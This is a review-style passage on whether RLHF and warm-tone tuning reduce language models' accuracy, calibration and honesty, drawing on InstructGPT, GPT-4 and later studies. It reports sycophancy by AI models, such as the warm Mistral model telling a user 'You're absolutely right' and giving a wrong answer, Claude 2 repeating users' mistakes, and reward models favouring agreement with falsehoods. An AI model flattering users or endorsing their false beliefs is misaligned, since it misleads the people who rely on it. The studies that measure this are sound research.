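The PPO models also started from a different SFT run than the one in the SFT column. That run made only two passes over the demonstrations, and 10% of its training mix was the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on. This run probably reduced accuracy less than the one in the table, in which case subtracting the SFT column from the PPO column understates how much PPO reduced accuracy.

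The PPO model mostly held up on tests where it only had to choose between options, but it usually did worse when it had to write. Its zero-shot accuracy rose from 56% to 70% on RTE, a test of whether one statement follows from another, and from 90% to 92% on labelling the sentiment of film reviews, while HellaSwag fell by less than four points. When it had to write out a translation or an answer about a passage, its scores fell by between 8 and 21 points, though its summaries of news articles improved slightly. For multiple-choice tests, the team took whichever option the model gave the highest average probability per token, so the model never had to write anything. If the team had used only these tests, they would have missed most of the losses.

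People who compared the models' answers still preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt 71% of the time. These figures are for the PPO-ptx version, but PPO alone received similar ratings.

### Repairs that leave the reward alone

PPO-ptx keeps the reward and the KL penalty and adds a third term to the objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining text}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

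Each update now moves the model towards higher reward and towards better prediction of ordinary text $z$ from GPT-3's original training set. Ouyang and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pieces of this text for every answer the model wrote in training, which roughly doubled the training time.

The extra term raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's and returned the few-shot SQuAD score to GPT-3's level. DROP and translation scores recovered only partly, with zero-shot DROP regaining about two of the more than fourteen points it had lost. Human preference for the model's answers hardly changed.

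A stronger KL penalty did not work nearly as well. On the smallest model (1.3 billion parameters), the team raised the penalty to 100 times the usual strength and measured drift from GPT-3 itself. The reward dropped sharply, and scores on SQuAD and DROP still did not fully recover. A likely reason is that the penalty acts only on the prompts in the reinforcement learning data, which seldom call for reading comprehension. Those prompts came from customers, and about 57% of customers' prompts were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while only about 18% were for classification and question answering.

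The PPO-ptx results are the best evidence in InstructGPT that accuracy fell because of forgetting rather than a misdirected reward. If raters had preferred wrong answers, restoring the right ones should have made raters like the model less, but it didn't. The evidence is weaker for the lost accuracy that PPO-ptx did not recover.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) looked for ways to reduce the loss in task performance without using a model's original training data, which most developers who tune open models can't access. They fine-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, a small open model, on shared ChatGPT conversations, then measured the loss from RLHF against this fine-tuned model, not the base model.

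Preference tuning mainly used rejection sampling, which trains the model on the highest-reward answer from several sampled for each prompt. Each round used 2,048 prompts, with 32 answers to each. As the reward rose over ten rounds, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse. Common-sense question answering first improved and then declined, so stopping early and testing only that ability would have shown a gain.

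The team then compared ways to limit the damage. These included stopping early, penalising changes to the parameters, restricting training to a small set of added parameters, and training the model to imitate its earlier self. All of them reduced the tax, but they also gave up some reward. The best trade-off came from something much simpler, which was to average the parameters of the model before preference tuning, $\theta_0$, with those of the tuned model, $\theta$:

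$$\theta_{\text{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

A developer can choose $\alpha$ after training is over, with almost no extra computation. Averaging also beat replaying original training text (the idea behind PPO-ptx) on common sense and translation, but not on reading comprehension. Lin and colleagues suggest that any practical sample of the original text is too small to cover everything the model had learned.

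Lin and colleagues then averaged different layers of the network separately. Averaging only the layers nearest the input improved both the reward and the benchmark scores. A refined version, with a different $\alpha$ for each third of the network, also helped Zephyr-7B-β, a larger model that other developers had tuned with DPO. Its reading comprehension score rose from 37.5 to 38.9, its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2, and its win rate against GPT-4, as judged by GPT-4, from 8.1% to 9.3%. These gains are small, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the alignment tax remained.

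"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" treats the alignment tax, the accuracy a model loses in preference tuning, as a case of catastrophic forgetting from the outset. Averaging the model's weights from before and after tuning cannot establish that, because it undoes part of whatever the training did, including any bad habits learned from the reward. The result for the input layers is more informative, because averaging only those layers raised both reward and accuracy. If the two were at odds, a change that raised one should have lowered the other.

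### Does a larger model escape the tax?

Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) whether alignment training compromises a model's capabilities. For large models, their answer was "an almost-categorical no".

They tuned models ranging from 13 million to 52 billion parameters and averaged accuracy over seven tests of knowledge, common sense and story completion. The small models lost accuracy, which the team calls "severe 'alignment taxes'". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters beat their untuned versions zero-shot and roughly matched them few-shot. These larger models improved on every test except TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

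This seems to contradict the results for InstructGPT, whose largest model was more than three times the size of Anthropic's largest. Bai and colleagues expect larger models to forget less, and cite earlier research to that effect. But the larger InstructGPT models lost a larger share of their scores, so size alone cannot explain how Anthropic's models avoided such losses. On zero-shot SQuAD, the PPO models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters lost 13%, 19% and 32% of GPT-3's score at the same size. On zero-shot DROP, they lost 17%, 38% and 52%.

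Other differences between the projects could explain the results. Anthropic did not fine-tune its models on written demonstrations, the step that most reduced InstructGPT's zero-shot DROP score. It also did not test translation or reading comprehension of the kind in SQuAD and DROP, where InstructGPT's losses were largest. The choice of tests cannot fully explain the results, because both projects used HellaSwag, and scores on it rose for Anthropic's large models but fell for InstructGPT before the repair. Bai and colleagues point out that all of the human feedback came from conversations with 52-billion-parameter models. The small models were therefore learning from comparisons between answers quite unlike their own.

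In an early test on code, the same team applied its ordinary RLHF process to models it had already fine-tuned on Python from GitHub. The feedback came from people who mostly weren't programmers, and the conversations contained hardly any code. RLHF again made the small models worse on HumanEval and the large ones better.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, they measured pass@k for $k$ from 1 to 100. To keep the randomness settings from deciding the outcome, they tried ten combinations for each model and kept the best result at each $k$. The tuned model scored higher at every $k$, so any loss of variety did not make it worse than the untuned model on repeated attempts.

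The gain was modest, however, and adding a couple of code examples to the untuned model's prompt helped slightly more than RLHF did. This suggests that preference tuning made the model better at recognising what the exercise required, but not better at programming. When the prompt contained buggy code, which usually makes a model write worse code, the tuned model did no better than the untuned one. Comparing a tuned model with a poorly prompted base model makes tuning look more effective than it is, which may explain some of the reported "alignment bonuses".

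### GPT-4 on exams and on medical questions

For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI tested GPT-4 on the multiple-choice questions from a collection of exams, before and after post-training. Post-training covers everything done to a model after it has learned to predict text, including RLHF. The average score was 73.7% before and 74.0% after, and OpenAI concluded that post-training did not substantially alter the model's capability.

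Behind that average, 13 of the 28 exams and exam sections went up and 15 went down, some of them by a lot:

| Exam (multiple choice) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3% | 71.7% |
| AMC 12 (mathematics contest) | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| US chemistry olympiad, local section | 51.7% | 63.3% |
| AP Microeconomics | 90.0% | 76.7% |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 77.9% | 74.7% |

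Many of these swings are probably noise. AP Chemistry has 60 multiple-choice questions, so its 13-point rise comes from eight questions, and the AMC 12 has only 25 questions. The average also gives every exam equal weight, and without the AMC 12 the untuned model would be ahead by 75.7% to 75.6%. The result rules out a large overall loss on this kind of exam, but not a loss of two or three points in particular subjects.

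Nori, King and colleagues (2023), in *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, found that the released version of GPT-4 was less accurate than the base model on medical exams and benchmarks. The team, four researchers from Microsoft and one from OpenAI, had access to the base model and summarise its advantage as 3–5%. On the four-option US version of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the base model scored 86.1% and the released model 81.4%, each with five solved examples in the prompt.

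The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because both teams found a loss in medicine. OpenAI's collection includes one medical exam, the Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program, which is large, with 1,080 questions. The base model scored 3.2 points higher on it than the tuned model, but OpenAI's average also includes subjects in which the tuned model gained. The reason for the loss in medicine isn't clear. A general loss of memorised facts doesn't explain it well, because GPT-4's scores on three sommelier tests of wine knowledge all rose by two or three points.

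Differences in how the two teams prompted the models may also have affected the results. OpenAI had the model write an explanation before choosing a letter, while Nori and colleagues made it give the letter immediately, using a setting that blocked any other reply. Their prompt for the base model ended where the letter belonged, which suits a system built to continue text. For the released model, they rewrote the prompt as a conversation.

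Their results suggest that the prompt accounts for part of the gap. Averaged over the 18 exam steps and question sets they list, the base model led by about 3.7 points with no solved examples and 2.5 points with five. On Step 2 of a practice exam for the US medical licence, the lead shrank from 5.9 points to 2.0. Some of the released model's errors without examples were evidently due to the unfamiliar format, not a lack of knowledge. The base model still led with five examples, though these may not remove every disadvantage of an unfamiliar format.

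Two results count against the objection that forcing a chat model to answer with a letter hides its ability because it can't reason in writing first. Nori and colleagues saw no benefit from asking the released model to think step by step on a sample licensing exam, though they add that a different wording might have worked better. Accuracy also fell after preference tuning on OpenAI's own medical exam, where the model did write an explanation.

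Neither comparison separates the effects of the different parts of post-training. OpenAI withheld the details of its training method, but it mentions several ingredients besides ordinary human feedback, including additional supervised training data and a set of GPT-4 classifiers that gave extra reward for refusing harmful requests in the right style and for not refusing harmless ones. If one ingredient lowered accuracy and another raised it by the same amount, the scores would show no change. Pipelines that add RLVR after preference tuning make this problem worse, since training on checkable answers could hide an earlier loss.

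The GPT-4 results also leave out most of what people use a chat model for. OpenAI did not compare the two versions on free-response questions, because its way of collecting written answers probably favoured a model that follows instructions. That was reasonable, but InstructGPT had lost most on tasks with written answers. GPT-4's other published scores come from a mix of the two versions. The exam results in OpenAI's main table came from the tuned model, which is the one the public used, but the 86.4% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and the 67.0% on HumanEval came from the base model.

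### Where tuned models are more accurate

Preference tuning clearly improves accuracy on some tests, most strikingly on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. With a plain question-and-answer prompt, automatic graders judged 25% of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3's answers to be both true and informative, compared with 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 75% after PPO. Ouyang and colleagues describe the improvement more cautiously, as about twice as many truthful and informative answers as GPT-3.

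Nearly all of this gain came from the PPO stage, which critics of RLHF blame for lost accuracy. The theory offers a plausible reason. A base model predicts likely text, which includes popular myths. Raters whose instructions emphasise truthfulness will often prefer the correction if they recognise the myth, so correct answers earn a higher reward. The model also starts out right a quarter of the time, so training can draw on plenty of correct and incorrect answers.

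A model can score well on truthfulness by saying very little. When the question-and-answer prompt was combined with an instruction to "reply 'I have no comment' unless you are completely certain", the SFT model's share of true answers rose to 85%, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. With the same prompt, 59% of the PPO model's answers were both true and informative.

GPT-4 followed a similar pattern. OpenAI reports that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA but improved greatly after RLHF. OpenAI had not checked whether the post-training data contained any of the questions, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Bai and colleagues also found a gain for their large models, which grew with model size. Although they had told their raters that "lying isn't helpful", they did not expect human feedback to be the best way to make a model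 honest. They note that raters no longer penalise errors once the errors become subtle enough.

In everyday tasks such as summarising a text, where the answer should use only information from the source, contractors found invented information in 41% of GPT-3's outputs and 21% of InstructGPT's. These tasks are closer to real use than a multiple-choice exam, but the contractors were hired and instructed in much the same way as the people whose choices had trained InstructGPT, so they might have missed the same errors.

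These gains make it hard to defend a single figure for the alignment tax. The same training made InstructGPT better at resisting myths and worse at translating French, so a developer could report a net loss or a net gain depending on which benchmarks went into the average. The losses by themselves also don't show that a more pleasant tone caused them, because tuning changed the content of the answers as well as their tone. Testing whether tone was the cause requires a control in which only the tone of the training data differs.

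### Confidence after tuning

Post-training barely changed GPT-4's accuracy on OpenAI's exams, but it made the model's calibration worse. OpenAI measured calibration on a subset of MMLU by recording the probability that the model gave to each of the options A to D, grouping these probabilities into bins, and checking how often the options in each bin were correct. The base model's probabilities closely matched how often the options were correct. After post-training they matched much less well, and OpenAI writes that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

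The solution to the RLHF objective suggests one way this can happen without any change in accuracy. Suppose a model gives 70% to its preferred option and 30% to the alternative, and that its preferred option is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated. Now suppose that the reward model scores the preferred option one point higher, whether or not it is right, perhaps because the model argues for it more fluently. With a KL coefficient of 0.5, tuning multiplies the odds by about 7.4, and the probability of the preferred option rises to

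$$\frac{0.7\times7.39}{0.7\times7.39+0.3}\approx95\%$$

The model still picks the same option and is still right 70% of the time, but it now gives that option a probability close to 100%. A test that counts only right and wrong answers would show no loss of accuracy. OpenAI did not identify the cause in GPT-4, so this is only a possible mechanism, but it fits Bai and colleagues' remark that models tuned with reinforcement learning tend to have much narrower output distributions.

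A model can be worse calibrated than its base model and still be well calibrated. Nori and colleagues tested the released GPT-4 on US medical licensing questions. When it gave its chosen answers an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5, at a similar level of confidence, was right only 55% of the time. A more capable model can therefore be better calibrated than its predecessor even if post-training worsened its own calibration. However, GPT-4 answered most of the medical questions correctly, which limits how far its confidence could exceed its accuracy.

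Both studies measured the probabilities behind a multiple-choice letter, which few users see. Tuning can push the confidence a model expresses in words in the opposite direction, toward hedging. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that such hedging arose partly because they had told their contractors to reward answers that acknowledged the limits of a model's knowledge, and the reward model learned to favor those answers.

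## Experiments that change only the tone of the training data

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) tried to change only the tone of a model's answers, to see whether that is enough to reduce accuracy. They collected 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that people had shared online and used GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's 3,667 replies warmer. They told GPT-4o to express empathy, reassure the user, say "we" and write casually, but to leave every fact unchanged. They then fine-tuned five chat models, ranging from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten conversations. The models learned by imitating the warm replies, without a reward model or human choices between replies.

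### Warm models made more mistakes

The team tested each model before training and after two passes through the data. They used 500 questions from each of TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA, and 125 prompts that invite a model to endorse disinformation, such as conspiracy theories. The models gave free-form answers, which GPT-4o graded.

Before training, the models got between 4% and 35% of answers wrong, depending on the task. After they were trained to be warm, the error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average rise was 7.4 points. These figures are from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, published in *Nature*. The preprint's figures were almost the same, with a rise of 5.2 points on disinformation, but the title changed from "makes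 them less reliable" to the more cautious "can reduce accuracy".

The abstracts of both versions give a larger range, 10 to 30 points. That can't be the typical result on plain questions, because the average rise was below 10 points on every task. In the University of Oxford's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) use the top of the range, describing warm chatbots as "up to 30% less accurate".

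The gap in error rates between warm and original models generally grew when the team added personal remarks to the questions. It reached 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, but shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed deference to the model. The team also added false beliefs, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate was then 11 points higher than the originals', compared with about 7 points higher when the user stated no belief or emotion. So roughly four of the 11 points reflect extra agreement with the user, and the rest are errors that warm models tended to make anyway.

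When asked who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000, the warm version of Mistral-Small apologised for an earlier mix-up and told the user "You're absolutely right", although the user hadn't claimed anything. It wrongly named John Swinney, who succeeded the leader who resigned. The rewriting instructions had called for replies that validate the user's feelings. A model trained on such replies may also learn to validate beliefs, in which case the experiment changed slightly more than tone.

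### What the cold models ruled out

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations. The warm models kept their scores on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, except for Llama-3.1-8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as before. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only from 7.4 points to 7.0.

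The most important check was to train three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and unemotional). Their error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. If fine-tuning on these conversations reduced accuracy regardless of tone, the cold models should have got worse too.

However, comparing warm with cold training may exaggerate the damage that warmth does, because the cold replies weren't neutral. GPT-4o made them by removing the warmth from the warm replies, which also made them more concise and direct, and that style may itself help a model answer correctly. The *Nature* version acknowledges that the two sets of replies may differ in more than warmth. The training settings also differed when GPT-4o was the model being trained. Cold training was unstable at the learning-rate multiplier used for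 warm training, so the team lowered it from 0.25 to 0.1. A lower learning rate would probably do less damage whatever the tone.

### The same conversations with the original replies

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing neutral condition. They rebuilt the dataset from the same public source, with 15,870 conversations, and used it to train two copies each of three models of about 8 billion parameters. One copy was trained on ChatGPT's original replies (neutral) and the other on warm rewrites. Each cell below gives the score before training, after neutral training and after warm training.

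| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.39 / 0.25 / 0.41 | 0.83 / 0.84 / 0.80 | 0.82 / 0.55 / 0.59 |
| HumanEval | 0.43 / 0.44 / 0.47 | 0.76 / 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.63 / 0.61 / 0.66 |
| TriviaQA | 0.66 / 0.64 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.49 / 0.45 | 0.49 / 0.35 / 0.44 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.74 / 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.82 / 0.73 / 0.76 | 0.73 / 0.70 / 0.71 |
| MedQA | 0.59 / 0.57 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.63 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.58 / 0.59 |
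| MASK honesty | 0.50 / 0.34 / 0.42 | 0.31 / 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.68 / 0.42 / 0.57 |

Neutral training lowered 15 of these 18 scores, and the warm copy matched or beat the neutral copy in 13 of the 18 comparisons. On TruthfulQA, the warm and neutral copies of Llama both lost nine points, so someone who compared only the warm copy with the original model would have attributed the loss to warmth. On HumanEval, Qwen3-8B fell from 0.76 to 0.63 whether it was trained on warm or neutral replies. These losses appeared in supervised training, as did InstructGPT's early loss on DROP.

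The most striking result is that Llama's GSM8K score fell by 0.14 with neutral data but rose by 0.02 with warm data, though this may not reflect a change in arithmetic ability. The test required a bare number in a fixed format, which may have discouraged the model from working through the problem. Without any training, a warm system prompt (instructions placed before the user's message) raised the same model's score from 0.39 to 0.65. Shi and colleagues suggest that the detailed prompt helped the model organise its reasoning. The score therefore depends heavily on how the model sets out its answer, and training on neutral data may have made the model less likely to set out its working.

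### Data matched to the tests

Shi and colleagues attribute most of the accuracy loss to a mismatch between the training conversations, which are long and varied, and the tests, which mostly ask single factual or reasoning questions. They built a second dataset of 4,803 examples, many taken from the training portions of the test benchmarks. After training for a warm tone on these examples, Llama lost one point on GSM8K and nothing on TruthfulQA or TriviaQA. DeepSeek-R1 lost nothing on any of the three, and Qwen3-8B lost between two and four points on each.

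The match between training and test data is only one possible reason. The second dataset was also less than a third the size of the first, so the models had less opportunity to forget. About 900 of its examples were GSM8K problems, and practice on similar problems could have offset a loss in accuracy. Practice can't explain why accuracy on TriviaQA held up, though, because the dataset contained no TriviaQA examples.

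MASK was the clear exception. It tests whether a model under pressure contradicts the answers it gives when asked directly. Warm training on the matched data lowered the honesty score for all three models, by 0.23, 0.09 and 0.13. A version with the tone adapted to each task (direct for mathematics, firm for correcting users, warm for emotional support) scored higher than the warm version every time. Uniform warmth may therefore still reduce honesty on this test, but the team did not train models on a neutral version of the matched dataset, and the adapted version also contained firm replies to mistaken users.

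### How far the two experiments can be compared

Llama-3.1-8B is the only model that both teams trained. Ibrahim and colleagues did not train a cold version of it or of one other model, so the reply supplies a control that the original study lacked. With that control, there are no longer grounds for blaming warmth for the 8-billion-parameter model's loss of accuracy. But the control doesn't explain why Qwen-32B, Llama-70B and GPT-4o stayed accurate after cold training and got worse after warm training. Larger models may forget less during training.

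Shi and colleagues also trained their models more than Ibrahim and colleagues had trained the open models. They used about ten times as many conversations for one pass instead of two, so their models processed about five times as many in total. They also used twice the learning rate, so each conversation changed the models more. Forgetting may therefore account for more of the loss in accuracy in their experiment than in the original one.

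Their neutral control has a flaw that mirrors the one in the cold control. The neutral replies are ChatGPT's original text, while the warm ones are rewrites. If rewriting tidied or otherwise improved the replies, the warm copies gained an advantage unrelated to tone. Neither team ran a fairer control, which would put the original replies through the same rewriting step with instructions to keep the tone neutral.

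The two studies also used different formats for TruthfulQA and MedQA. Ibrahim and colleagues graded free-text answers, while Shi and colleagues used multiple-choice versions. In the original study, warm models kept most of their scores on MMLU, which is multiple-choice, so a multiple-choice test might miss the losses in dispute.

The studies differ most in how they test sycophancy. Shi and colleagues asked for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research, and counted how often a model chose the user's view. The untrained models already did so at least 93% of the time, which left little room for warmth to increase the rate. These questions don't test whether a warm model accepts a false factual claim. Shi and colleagues also added emotional sentences to factual questions, which lowered accuracy on TriviaQA by five points for the warm Llama model and four for the original model. But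 that warm model was trained on the matched data, and the questions contained no false belief. The original finding that warm models agree more with mistaken users, especially sad ones, therefore still stands, though its only control has been cold models.

### Warm instructions without training

A system prompt does not change a model's parameters, so forgetting cannot explain a drop in accuracy caused by a warm prompt. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the warm prompt from the original study, its score fell from 0.732 to 0.620 on TriviaQA and from 0.915 to 0.846 on GSM8K.

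TriviaQA answers had to match the reference answer exactly, so a correct but chatty answer could fail, as Shi and colleagues point out. With an even more emotional prompt, the TriviaQA score was 0.720, although the model's replies to counselling questions scored higher for empathy. The fall in the TriviaQA score therefore isn't closely related to warmth, and part of it may come from casual phrasing.

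The same warm prompt halved Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on medical reasoning questions, from 0.434 to 0.217. This result is harder to dismiss because GPT-4o judged whether the answers had the right medical meaning. Yet HumanEval scores rose with this prompt, from 0.43 to 0.56 for Llama and from 0.69 to 0.84 for GPT-4o-mini. Warmth probably didn't cause the gains, since GPT-4o-mini scored just as well with a prompt that put accuracy first. The baseline prompt, which required concise answers, may have hurt its performance.

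More recent models are also somewhat more sycophantic with a warm prompt than with a neutral one, though a well-written warm prompt can limit the difference. *FIGS* (2026) compared a factual prompt with one that kept the same rules about holding a position under pressure but replaced the neutral tone with measured warmth. The warm prompt cut sycophancy by roughly half or more in all four models tested, and in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra it fell from 27.4% to 8.2%. The factual prompt reduced it by a further 5 to 18 points. That difference is a rough estimate of how much warmth increases sycophancy when a model also has clear instructions not to give in. However, with the factual prompt, the models more often failed to acknowledge users' emotions appropriately.

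### Rewarding empathy

In RLHF, raters who like agreement can favour a warm wrong answer over a plain correct one. Supervised training on warm replies includes no such preference, so an experiment on tone can show no harm from warmth even if rewarding warmth would be harmful.

Shi and colleagues came closer to RLHF in a smaller experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They followed a method from Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PERM*, in which the model first writes an analysis of the user's feelings and then a reply. A second language model scores how well the analysis understands the user ($r_{\text{res}}$), how well the reply expresses that understanding ($r_{\text{exp}}$) and how the user would probably receive it ($r_{\text{rec}}$). The empathy reward is the harmonic mean of the three:

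$$r_{\text{emp}}=\frac{3}{\frac{1}{r_{\text{res}}}+\frac{1}{r_{\text{exp}}}+\frac{1}{r_{\text{rec}}}}$$

Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 give a reward of 0.5, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.75, so warm wording can't make up for misreading the user. Smaller terms in the reward penalise long or poor-quality replies. The judge considers accuracy as part of quality but has no reference answer to check against. In the original *PERM* experiment, participants preferred the trained model's replies to the untrained model's more than 60% of the time, so this reward pushes a model towards answers people like.

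After 500 training steps, the empathy score on counselling questions rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5. The TriviaQA score fell from 0.35 to 0.29, and the MASK honesty score fell from 0.26 to 0.20. GSM8K and TruthfulQA scores did not change, and the HumanEval score rose from 0.45 to 0.49. These are small differences from a single training run. The fall on MASK is about eight of 125 prompts, and the rise on HumanEval is about seven of 164 problems.

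Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, had already trained the same model with a different empathy reward, a simulated user's mood at the end of a conversation of up to ten turns. Their best version raised the model's score on a test of emotional support from 13.3 to 79.2 out of 100. Its score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 77.8 to 76.6, while its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 26.7 to 28.0. Their other three versions also improved on LiveCodeBench. The team did not test factual recall, where Shi and colleagues found one of their two clearest losses.

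Neither experiment included a copy of the model trained the same way but with a reward unrelated to empathy. The drop in TriviaQA accuracy could therefore come from the empathy reward or from reinforcement learning on a narrow set of emotional conversations, whatever the reward.

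## Studies of what human raters reward besides correctness

A reward learned from people's choices can itself lower accuracy only if raters, or the reward models trained on their choices, prefer some wrong answers to right ones. Several teams have measured how often this happens and found that both usually prefer right answers, but less reliably when an error is hard to check.

### Agreement with the user

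Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for what raters had rewarded in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public helpfulness data. They had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. They then fitted a formula that predicts the rater's choice:

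$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{23}\alpha_i\phi_i\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs not used to fit it, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that best predicted which answer raters chose, though not always the top one. Raters also favored truthful answers. With everything else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that differed only in agreeing with the user would win at most about 56% of comparisons. That is close to the 55% in the earlier worked example where training lowered accuracy from 40% to 35%, but unlike these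 raters, the raters in that example gave no credit for correctness.

The team also directly compared agreeing with a user and correcting them, using 266 misconceptions. In each test, a user states a false belief and asks for a comment. The agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts as scored by a reward model, so it was unusually persuasive. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2, which was trained partly on human choices, scored this reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually beat the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply won 45% of the time. The bare corrections may have lost partly because they explained nothing, so the 95% figure probably overstates how much agreement itself raises the score.

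Five crowdworkers then compared each reply that agreed with a misconception to one that corrected it and explained why. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and they were not the people who held the false beliefs.

During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to praise texts that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so the reward can't have caused all of it.

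Agreeing with the user is often the right response, which makes it harder to interpret counts of how often raters reward agreement. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore used a language model to label each user's claim as valid, invalid, contested and so on, and to score how far each answer endorsed it. In a check on 299 examples, the model agreed with the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

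| Preference data | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral claims | Invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness and harmlessness data | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The moral claims include claims about relationships with other people. In 40% to 70% of pairs, depending on the dataset, the two answers were equally agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple story that raters generally like flattery. But they warn that a reward model may learn from many valid claims that agreement earns a high score, and then also give high scores to agreement with false claims.

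The largest number in the table comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that bias is worst when people judge replies to their own messages. But the datasets also differ in their questions, models and instructions to raters, so the comparison can't show whether the conjecture is right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments with similar results, in which users rated sycophantic answers as higher quality and were more willing to use them again.

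### Reward gaps in public reward models

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement with a falsehood. They took questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added either a wrong suggestion from the user or the challenge "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user.

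The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts, and the correcting answers did on the rest. The theory therefore predicts that light optimisation would make a model less sycophantic on most of these prompts. The team tested this with best-of-N selection and found that, as $N$ grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others.

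Across all prompts, however, a PPO-tuned model was more sycophantic than the SFT model it was compared with. A minority of prompts with large reward gaps can outweigh the majority in the overall result. The PPO model may also have changed in ways unrelated to these gaps.

A reward model can also exaggerate its raters' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared people's judgments with the scores of four reward models trained on the same public collection of preference data. The reward models' scores favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did, but favoured jargon and vague statements considerably more.

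Replacing human raters with general-purpose language models may make the problem worse. In the same study, language models used as judges preferred the sycophantic answer about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a language-model judge's scores. The trained model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often when the judge's instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy than when the instructions played those values down. The team chose these values because they were likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

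### Assertive wording

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they don't notice the error. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to score 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for overall quality, and another group to mark ten kinds of error in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

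In a second experiment, the team generated 1,500 texts, some with a hidden instruction to sound authoritative and some with one to sound cautious and uncertain. Because the instruction might change how many errors a text contained, the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each error type. Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive texts and smaller for cautious ones.

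This comes close to supporting the argument against RLHF, because the assertive tone that hid errors also went with higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68 across the texts. The correlation doesn't show which caused which, since better texts may also strike people as more assertive. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not an unbiased standard either.

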